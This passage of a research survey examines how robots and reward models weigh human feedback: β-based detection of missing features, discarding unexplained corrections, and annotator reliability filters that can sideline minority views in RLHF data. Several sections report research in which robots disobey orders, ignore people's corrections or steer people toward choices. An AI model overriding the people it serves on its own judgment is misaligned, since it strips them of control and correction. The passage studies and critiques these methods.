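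A learner can respond to the same evidence by asking the person about the feedback or by discarding it. The choice depends on the setting, for instance on how disruptive an interruption would be, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), uses a low β as the cue for the person to teach the robot a new feature.

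*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) adopts the test, but interprets a low β as a sign that the person hasn't decided what to do. Its robot then tries to influence them towards an efficient choice. This is reasonable if, as the paper assumes, the person and the robot both know the full set of goals. But if the set is incomplete, the robot could steer someone who knows exactly what they want towards something else.

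The point where the learner's estimate settles can also be a warning sign. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), the robot starts with a region of possible goals and narrows it as people correct the direction of its movements. The paper proves that if the right goal is outside the starting region, the estimate ends up on that region's edge, so a final estimate very close to the edge suggests misspecification. This check uses a whole run of corrections instead of judging each one as it arrives.

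### Learning from a push

A robot can work through 171 pairs at leisure after a demonstration, but it has to respond to a push at once. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues replaced the table of pairs with a shortcut that estimates β from wasted effort:

1. The software extends the push into a whole new path and works out that path's features.
2. It searches for the gentlest push that would have produced the same features.
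3. It compares the actual push u with this ideal push u\*, and estimates β as k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)). Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people are supposed to mind effort.
4. It converts the estimate into a probability that some goal on its list explains the push.
5. It changes the weights in proportion to that probability.

If the person pushes straight down and the arm ends up nearer the table, they wasted little effort, so the difference in step 3 is small and β is high. If they push mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, a much gentler push would have lowered it as far, so β is low and the robot concludes that they probably weren't trying to lower it.

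The final step is the correction update:

new θ = old θ − α · p · (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

α is the step size, and p is the probability that the push is explained, given the estimate of β and the features of the new path. At p = 1 this is the standard rule, which treats every push as meaningful. At p = 0.1 the robot takes a tenth of the step, and at p = 0 it keeps its old goal.

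To compare explained and unexplained pushes, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. They then analysed the recorded pushes with different sets of features. A push counted as explained if the set included the feature the person was correcting, so the same push could be explained with one set and unexplained with another. β was close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher for explained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The values for explained pushes varied a lot because some people were better at correcting the arm than others.

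That variation matters because this version of β measures physical skill as well as the fit between a person and a model. Someone with a tremor or a weak grip would presumably waste more effort, and could get a low p even when they care about something the robot represents. Bobu and colleagues didn't test this. They say the method needs this sort of calibration data, that they can't yet automate the calibration, and that the robot stops detecting misspecification altogether if one parameter is set too high or too low.

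### What happened with people's demonstrations

In the demonstration studies, 12 people guided the robot arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard, past a laptop, to a point just above the table. The robot always had the same three features, for speed, the table and the laptop. The researchers told people what to prioritise and so knew the right answer.

When the researchers asked people to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the learner to the right goal with high confidence. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 made the learner more certain of the goal than a single good demonstration had, but the most likely β fell from about 100 to about 1. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a concern the robot had no feature for, β was low under every goal. Both results matched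 the method's predictions, but two further set-ups caused problems.

In one case, the learner mistook people's concern for their bodies for a concern about the laptop. The arm started from a different position, so some people's paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop. For those paths, the learner put high confidence on the laptop goal and gave no sign of misspecification. This is the (0,1) case from the example, with real people. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies, regardless of the laptop, and for those paths β stayed low. All 12 people wanted the arm to avoid their bodies, but whether the robot misread or ignored them depended on the route they happened to take.

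In the opposite failure, the robot had a feature for what people were demonstrating. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the software measured by adding up the distance from the table at every point on the path. The path with the lowest total drops straight to the table and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. The learner treated this as noise, and a single demonstration didn't clearly identify the goal. The feature's exact definition of nearness didn't fit the way people express it. Fricker's distinction between gaps in content and gaps in style is a fairly close parallel.

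More data helped with both problems. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the learner identified the table goal with a reasonably high β and became less confident in the false laptop goal. But this worked because the researchers had given all 12 people the same instruction. If people want different things, combining their demonstrations can lead the learner to treat a minority's wish as noise.

Additional data also has to be varied. Bobu and colleagues say that a varied set of examples makes it less likely that one wrong goal can explain them all. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) ran into the same problem in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They placed a cup next to a laptop and moved the robot arm to teach it to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models they tried identified the laptop as the object to avoid, because every path away from one object also led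 away from the other. They got much closer with one of the models by moving the laptop itself.

A richer model doesn't clearly solve this either. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score the robot's behaviour without a fixed list of features, so people can teach the robot tasks its designers didn't foresee. This reduces the number of wishes the robot can't represent, but with so many possible goals, a low β is also less likely to give a warning.

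### Fewer false lessons, but no more understanding

The main evidence for discounting is a user study in which 12 people corrected a robot as it worked. Each person tried a robot that learned from every push and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked. The robot carried a cup too high in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

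Bobu and colleagues measured regret, meaning how far the features of the robot's path ended up from those of the path people were supposed to teach it. They also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, since a robot that keeps picking up false lessons and dropping them again will have a long path through the possible weights. Estimating β made a significant difference overall on regret (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058) and on the distance the weights travelled (F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001). In both cases, the benefit depended on whether the robot had the feature:

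| Measure | The robot had the feature | The robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

The method therefore reduced false learning when a feature was missing, with no detectable cost when it wasn't.

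The survey results are more mixed. People reported significantly less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, such as less need to undo their own corrections (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). They reported no significant improvement in whether the robot understood how they wanted the task done (F(1,7) = 0.55, p = 0.46) or in whether it did the task as they wanted (F(1,7) = 0.88, p = 0.348). The printed degrees of freedom don't match these p-values, but the first result would still be significant with them, at a p of about 0.02.

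With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in how well people felt the robot understood them. But there is little reason to expect a large one, because a robot that discards a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table but still doesn't know that the angle matters. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior".

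The participants were six men and six women aged 18 to 30 from the campus community. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. The researchers showed them all the same path to teach, which made it possible to measure regret but meant that nobody in the study brought a concern the researchers hadn't already thought of.

### The case for ignoring people sometimes

A learner that trusts every input will learn wrong goals. In one example from Bobu and colleagues, a person pushed a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. A robot that trusted every push learned weights for that feature that nobody had intended, and its arm began to swing up and down. A robot that estimated β learned almost nothing from the same sort of push and kept moving smoothly.

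The danger is greater when a robot acts on its guess while the person is still moving. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm and the software blends their commands with its own. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) steered a simulated arm along the ideal path to a target that was missing from the software's model. An ordinary Bayesian learner quickly assigned a probability of almost 1 to one of the targets in the model. That target explained the movement poorly, but the others explained it even worse, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. A robot that divided control according to those probabilities would have left the person with almost no control.

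Zurek and colleagues instead propose giving the person a share of control equal to 1/β, up to a maximum of 1. If β is 4 for the most likely target, the person keeps a quarter of the control, and if β is 1 or less, they have full control. In a study with 11 users, this did no worse than a standard method of assistance when the target was among the software's possible goals. When it wasn't, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and needed less effort (p = 0.0005) than with the standard method. The standard method pulled them towards the wrong place and at times stopped them from pouring out a cup. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) likewise reports that assistance built on a wrong or unknown set of goals frustrated people and made them perform worse.

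The survey results in the study by Zurek and colleagues match those from the survey on corrections. When the robot had not learned the task, people rated every method low on usefulness and on how well it understood them. The ratings improved only after people had demonstrated the new task five times and the robot had learned it. Before that, the robot's caution left people about as well off as they would have been with no assistance.

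*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general argument for overriding people. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that works out the person's preferences from their orders and acts on those. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't hand over control because a child has pressed a button by accident. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right and people make mistakes, the best robot of the second kind does better than the obedient one. In the long run, the advantage is largest with the people who make the most mistakes.

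The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model in simulation, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding unnecessary features did much less harm. The robot became somewhat more obedient but still did better than the purely obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

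They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that picks whichever goal best fits the evidence should agree with the first order it receives, unless no goal on its list could make that order the best choice, as with (1,1) in the example. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have agreed if that order had come first. If it would often have disagreed, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

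In the methods of Milli and colleagues and of Zurek and colleagues, the robot defers to the person when it can't explain their input. Under the discard rule for corrections, it instead returns to its own plan once the person lets go. All three approaches protect the robot from false lessons. Avoiding false lessons is a strong reason not to learn a goal from input that fits none, but a much weaker reason to carry on as if the person hadn't intervened. Carrying on is still defensible when the input may well be an accident, such as somebody bumping into the arm while reaching for a plate.

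### A test with imprecise teachers

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) compared the discard rule with their own method. Andrea Bajcsy worked on both papers, but a group at Virginia Tech led this one. Their version of the discard rule ignores any push that doesn't line up with one of the robot's features. They expected it to filter out accidental pushes, but noted that the robot might never learn anything from a very imprecise person.

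Twelve people, with an average age of about 23, taught a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm and regret was lower than with the discard rule or a method that learns about one feature at a time (p < 0.05 for both comparisons). With the two older methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time and regret stayed high, while others gave up after a few corrections. Mehta and colleagues don't report how many gave up or which of the two methods they were using.

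This study concerns imprecise teaching more than missing features, and in its simulations the researchers gave the discard rule every feature the task needed. It therefore suggests that the robot may throw away feedback about things it could have understood, a drawback of discarding that the earlier user study didn't find. But the user study left out the standard rule, which takes every push at face value, so we can't tell from it whether discarding did worse than that rule. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own method, in which a very unsteady user with a familiar goal could be mistaken for someone with a new one.

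StROL gets part of its advantage from a different assumption, its designers' description of which preferences are likely. Before anyone uses it, it learns to interpret unclear pushes as expressions of those preferences. This helps people whose preferences the designers expected. In the user study, the designers had expected the preferences for two of the three tasks, although StROL's average regret was also low on the third. Mehta and colleagues warn that if this adjustment is too strong, people can't teach the robot preferences outside the expected range. The robot would then respond readily to pushes from someone with an unusual preference but keep learning the wrong thing.

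### Individual users and social groups

These experiments show that a learner can ignore or misread a careful person, but not that it does so more often to some social groups than to others. The researchers chose which feature to leave out and then told participants to care about it, so the missing concern had nothing to do with who the participants were. The participants were also too few and too alike to compare groups afterwards. Ten of the 11 users in the study by Zurek and colleagues were men aged between 20 and 30, most of them with a technical background.

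The method also judges each push separately, so a person whose first push gets a low β can still get a high one for the next. This does less harm than giving an annotator one reliability score and applying it to everything they submit. But it doesn't help someone who keeps pushing about the same missing feature, since each push gets a low β for the same reason.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses a larger collection of corrections, 876 from 120 people, to study what a robot can learn from the timing of corrections as well as from how people move the arm. The paper cites the work on β but instead tests how well a learner can infer people's goals and predict their next correction. With that many people, researchers could at least check whether unexplained corrections come evenly from everyone or mostly from a few. If they came mostly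 from a few, the next step would be to find out whether those people were clumsy or shared a concern that the robot had no feature for.

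## Reliability scores and spam filters for annotators

People who build training datasets may have hundreds of annotators and many thousands of labels, and they often score each annotator instead of each label. They then give less weight to everything a low-scoring annotator submitted, or discard it.

The simplest score is how often someone agrees with the majority. *SherLIiC* (2019), a test of whether one statement implies another, called this share "trust", excluded workers who scored below 0.8 and collected replacement answers. Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) used a looser cutoff for agreement in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*. They asked crowd workers whether computer-generated pictures of people trying on clothes looked natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural. They then removed anyone who failed check questions with obvious answers,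 gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. Together these rules cut the dataset from 1,149,144 ratings to 480,412.

The 60% cutoff is lenient, because someone picking among three answers at random would disagree with the majority about two thirds of the time. Hirakawa and colleagues then discarded whole questionnaires on which people agreed too little. Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing people who disagree raises agreement whatever their reasons for disagreeing, but the researchers take the increase as a sign of better data.

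### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Agreement with the majority is a crude measure because the majority is sometimes wrong. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more careful method, and many later ones build on it. It estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each annotator's error rates, such as how often they answer "harmful" when the true label is "acceptable".
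3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let π(t) be the share of items whose true label is t, and let Cⱼ(t, y) be the probability that annotator j answers y when the true label is t. Then:

P(the true label is t, given the answers) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

There is one C for each annotator who labelled the item. The guesses are probabilities, so in the next round an item that is 80% likely to be harmful counts as four fifths of a harmful item and one fifth of an acceptable one.

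The C values for one annotator form a table called a confusion matrix. Its diagonal holds the annotator's chance of being right for each true label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) explains that the usual way to get a single quality score from the matrix is to average this diagonal.

Dawid–Skene works well when every item has one right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests it on twelve simulated annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the two adversarial annotators, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators made more errors on one kind of item than on the other.

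Dawid–Skene doesn't need an answer key, but it assumes that a single right answer exists. Multiplying the C values also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If three annotators share a view that the others don't hold, the method can only record them as three people who keep making the same mistakes.

### Seven annotators against three

Suppose ten people label items as harmful or acceptable. Seven belong to a majority group and three to a minority group. They are all equally careful, and each gives their own group's view 95% of the time. The two groups' views differ on 30% of the items.

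The seven nearly always outvote the three on those items, so the majority group's view becomes the "true" label. A minority annotator gives that label 95% of the time where the groups agree and 5% of the time where they don't:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

The minority annotators therefore score 68% and the majority annotators 95%, though they are equally good at expressing their own group's view. If errors are equally likely in both directions, Bayes' rule gives each vote a weight equal to the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy:

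- Each majority annotator gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- Each minority annotator gets ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

The three minority votes now add up to 2.26 out of 22.87, so their share has fallen from 30% to about 10%. In practice they have no influence on which label wins, because even when the majority group splits four to three, its one-vote margin is worth 2.94, more than the minority's three votes together.

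A pipeline that removes everyone below 70% would remove all three minority annotators, as would the *SherLIiC* cutoff of 0.8. The rule used by Hirakawa and colleagues would keep them, since they disagree with the majority only 32% of the time. If the two groups differed on more than half of the items, the minority's accuracy would fall below 50% and their weights would turn negative. Their vote for "harmful" would then count as evidence that the item was acceptable.

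Dawid–Skene can still discount a minority's warnings, even though its full table of error rates is more discriminating than a single accuracy figure. Suppose the minority finds all the disputed items harmful, the majority finds them acceptable, and the majority finds 72% of all items acceptable. A minority annotator's "acceptable" vote then gets a weight of 2.44, close to the 2.94 for a majority annotator, but their "harmful" vote gets only 0.80. The "harmful" votes therefore count for little, although they are the only information these annotators could have added.

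### Reliability scores in preference learning

The same idea appears in preference models that replace the single β in the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate βⱼ for each annotator j.

Liu and colleagues cite several studies that use βⱼ to measure reliability or expertise. If the scores of the two answers in every pair differ by one point, the best-fitting βⱼ is the log-odds that the annotator agrees with the scores. Once a reward model has learned the majority's view, the majority annotators in the example would get a β of 2.94 and the minority annotators 0.75.

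These scores can also affect whom developers ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send questions to the annotators whose answers should be most informative. When two answers are nearly equal, the information in a choice between them grows with the square of β, so the system would estimate that a majority annotator provides about fifteen times as much information as a minority one. It would then send minority annotators fewer questions and collect less of the evidence that could correct its model of them.

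Liu and colleagues point out another problem with using a single β, which is that someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some newer methods let β vary with the type of prompt. Others predict it from facts about the annotator, such as demographic background. This could make things worse, because a new annotator might get a low β before answering any questions.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid–Skene directly to RLHF data. Each annotator can prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie. The method then works as follows:

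1. It runs Dawid–Skene to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most likely true preference for each pair of answers.
2. It drops every pair for which the most likely result is a tie.
3. For each remaining pair, it weights the votes by reliability and calculates how strongly they agree, with s running from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.
4. It multiplies the pair's influence on training by ½(tanh(s) + 1).

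The weighting in step 4 is mild. An evenly split pair gets 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88, so a contested pair keeps more than half the influence of an uncontested one. If the ten annotators split along group lines, with reliability scores of 95% in one group and 68% in the other, the pair would get a weight of about 0.6, and the model would learn the majority's preference from it.

Step 2 has a larger effect. On MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with Dawid–Skene. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues regard these pairs as ambiguous and likely to confuse the model. Many probably are, but they could include pairs on which two groups hold firm and opposite views.

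The method usually improved the models. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%, and without the weighting in steps 3 and 4 it was 45.4%, so most of the gain came from the estimates. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on the same test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. A single win rate doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse for people whose judgments counted for less.

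Huang and colleagues say they assume one true preference for each comparison, though they call it a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their scores also depend on how much data there is. Most of the MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator. The six positions scored between 0.48 and 0.70.

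### Spam filters and honest dissent

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters remove spammers or honest people who disagree. Besides removing people at random, they compared three methods:

- MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or falls back on a personal spamming habit, such as always answering "no". It scores people by how often they seem to give the true label.
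- CrowdTruth scores people by how well they agree with others, and penalises them less for disagreeing about ambiguous items.
- Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Fleisig and colleagues averaged it over all of a person's pairings.

For this they needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers. They considered 22 and could use only two, partly because researchers often lose the answers they filter out. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for safety, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 207 people answered 16 questions about their work, and the researchers had marked 40 of the workers as spammers.

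Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring people first and checked how accurately each method separated spammers from the rest. On the survey, no method was more accurate than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa were more accurate than keeping everyone while they removed fewer than 10% of people, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than keeping everyone.

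CrowdTruth also removed more honest disagreement than any other method. It reduced the variety of answers fastest, and on DICES-350 it moved the average rating away from that of the genuine annotators much faster than the other methods. MACE and Cohen's kappa did less damage, but every method distorted the averages once it removed enough people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. Since 15% to 19% of the people in these datasets were spammers, following this advice means keeping most of them.

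The methods worked poorly because they were designed for spammers who answer erratically. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked statistically like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave almost the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest annotators, whose answers change with the item. If most people answer "no" to most questions, somebody who always answers "no" will agree with them fairly often. In the ten-annotator example, with 72% of items labelled acceptable, someone who clicks "acceptable" every time scores 72% and passes the 70% cutoff that removes the three honest minority annotators.

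Simulated spammers produced the same pattern. All three methods detected spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa did worse than keeping every annotator. MACE detected all of these spammers in DICES-350, because it can learn that an annotator has a fixed answering habit. It failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who always gave that answer looked competent.

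This evidence covers only two datasets, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that some of the "spammers" may have been honest people whom the original researchers misjudged. They also measured the range of opinion, which doesn't show which groups lost members. Other researchers can seldom check this. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90% of the tasks, but often left out the annotators' demographics, how much they agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements.

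### A separate truth for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a version of MACE that distinguishes a dissenting group from spammers. MACE assigns each item one true label, while NUTMEG assigns one for each group, so an item can be harmful according to one group and acceptable according to another. An annotator either gives their own group's label or follows a spamming habit, and the model estimates how often they do each. In the ten-annotator example, all ten people could get the same high score.

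Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. The annotators labelled 500 items, with five labels per item. The groups held different views on some items, and some annotators answered at random part of the time. Five other methods, including majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE, stayed accurate about the majority's views but got steadily worse at recovering the minority's as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

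The simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes people do, so these are favourable conditions. Even so, the method had several weaknesses:

- It needs a lot of data on small groups. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views. With a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than fifteen. At five labels per item, about 59% of items would have no label from that smaller minority at all.
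- It overestimates disagreement between groups that nearly always agree and underestimates it between groups that nearly always disagree. Ivey and colleagues think this is because a few stray answers have a large effect at the extremes.
- Its accuracy on the minority's views fell by about four points as the rate of spam rose from zero to 25%.

Ivey and colleagues conclude that researchers should make sure each group labels enough items, instead of just collecting more labels overall.

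Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on its politeness labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on ordinary combined labels or on the raw answers. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. They think that people did disagree about offensiveness, but not along those demographic lines.

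That result shows a more basic limit of NUTMEG, which needs each annotator's group as input and assumes that members of a group share one view. If people scattered across the recorded groups share a concern, NUTMEG will still treat them as spammers. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping people by how they answer instead, but they didn't test this.

### Whom the filters remove

The same filter can remove similar numbers of people from each political group in one dataset and uneven numbers in another. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) removed every annotator with a CrowdTruth quality score below 0.1 from two American datasets of offensive comments. In a set of YouTube comments on news videos, this removed 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 Independents. In a set of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it removed 3 Democrats,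 12 Republicans and 2 Independents.

These are counts, not rates, so the second result could partly reflect how many people from each party took part. The Republicans in that dataset agreed less than expected both with other raters and with one another. Low agreement within the group suggests carelessness or a divided group more than a shared minority view. After the filter, agreement among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.185 to 0.307, so the group looked more united than it had been. In the YouTube dataset, Democrats agreed significantly less than expected with everyone else, but the filter didn't remove more of them. These results make it hard to predict which group a filter will affect in a new dataset.

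Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored annotators' inconsistency without comparing people with one another, and found no clear link between inconsistency and demographics. They studied PluriHarms, in which people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. For each annotator and each type of harm, such as privacy, they divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 for privacy means that the person's ratings of privacy prompts are no more alike than their ratings of prompts in general.

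Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict this ratio for 97 annotators from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. None of these predicted it well. This counts against the idea that inconsistent annotators come mainly from particular demographic groups, though the researchers say they could have missed small effects.

Filtering on the ratio still changed the results. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11. A filter can therefore leave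 the demographic mix roughly unchanged and still remove a point of view, in this case a more permissive one. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

The ratio also doesn't quite measure self-contradiction. Someone who considers a few privacy prompts dangerous and the rest harmless could get a high ratio, even if they would rate each prompt the same way next week.

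### Comparing people with themselves

A more direct test is to show someone the same item twice. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one annotator rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost.

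*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images and videos are, flagged annotators whose repeated ratings of the same item varied unusually widely. It used separate checks for people who gave nearly the same rating every time or answered too fast. Together, the checks removed 16 of 145 annotators. No check depended on whether a person's tastes matched other people's.

The ten-annotator example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. If a careful annotator's slips are independent, their two answers to the same item will match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time in either group. The table compares the two groups with two kinds of spammer. It again assumes the majority finds 72% of items acceptable and the minority finds all the disputed items harmful.

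| Annotator | Agreement with the majority label | Average of the Dawid–Skene diagonal | Agreement with own repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority group | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Careful, minority group | 68% | 76% | 90.5% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks "acceptable" | 72% | 50% | 100% |

Scoring annotators by their agreement with others ranks the careful minority below the careful majority, and if the measure is simple agreement, below a spammer too. Scoring them by their consistency with themselves rates the two groups equally and exposes the random clicker, but gives a perfect score to the person who always clicks "acceptable". *XPASS-Vis* therefore needed a separate check for constant answers. That check could also flag an honest person who finds nearly everything acceptable, so it works best on a varied set of items.

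Repeated items give only a rough estimate of each person's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 repeats are the minimum, but even with 20, about one careful annotator in nine would, by chance, match their earlier answers 80% of the time or less. A developer who wants to remove people on this basis needs a low cutoff or more repeats.

A consistent annotator may also be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Repeated items can show that this person's ratings aren't random, but finding out what the ratings mean requires other methods, such as interviews.

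People can contradict themselves for reasons other than carelessness. Someone in Carmita Wood's position, who senses that something is wrong but has no concept for it, might rate the same item differently on different days. If such people came mostly from marginalised groups, a test of self-consistency would also rate those groups as less reliable. The demographic analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues gives no sign of this, but it measured how much ratings varied within a type of harm, not whether people gave the same answer twice.

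## Question formats, majority votes and shared reward models

A pipeline can keep every annotator, give them all the same weight and still lose a concern, without anyone deciding that a person is unreliable. The pipeline may never reach the people who have the concern, or its questions may not let them express it. If the concern does make it into the labels, a majority vote or a shared reward model can still remove it.

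### Who gets asked, and about what

American workers on Mechanical Turk are whiter and younger than the country as a whole, according to a 2016 Pew report cited by Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Crowdwork projects also often let one person label as much as they like, so a dataset may mostly reflect the views of its busiest annotators.

Recruiting a representative pool doesn't help much if only a few people label each item. Suppose 5% of annotators share an experience that bears on the task, and three randomly chosen people label each item. About 86% of items will have no annotator with that experience, and fewer than 1% will have a majority who share it.

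The wording of a task also affects how people answer. In an experiment that Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe, some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than to say that the relevant features were present. In another study, Venezuelan image labellers made apparent errors because the Spanish translations of some English words referred to slightly different objects. Checking their labels against an English answer key would have penalised them for these differences in translation.

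Many annotators know that they are guessing at what the client wants. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, over half wanted more context on confusing tasks, and over two thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that RLHF leaves people's values and situations implicit. For instance, two annotators who disagree about a blunt answer may be picturing different users.

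### Two answers that both miss the point

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want the reply to affirm their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can't express the preference that matters most to them.

As with two robot paths that match on a feature, the annotator's choice then carries no information about how much weight they give to religious content. The choice reflects whatever else differs between the answers, so if they pick the longer one, the reward model learns to favour length.

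In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis about RLHF and adults with ADHD, Mockaitytė (2025) points out that an annotator in a forced choice can't reject both answers. A tie button wouldn't solve this, because a tie means that two answers are equally good, not that both are bad. InstructGPT's annotators could say that both were bad, since they also rated each answer from 1 to 7. But OpenAI trained the reward model on pairs taken from the annotators' rankings, which record only which answer was better.

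*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, tested how often the available answers hide real differences between people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to reflect different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey:

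- traditional and religious values against secular and rational ones
- "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression

People's choices varied widely on both contrasts in every country. Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in English. Nearly all of the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, where only 41% of the human scores fell. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

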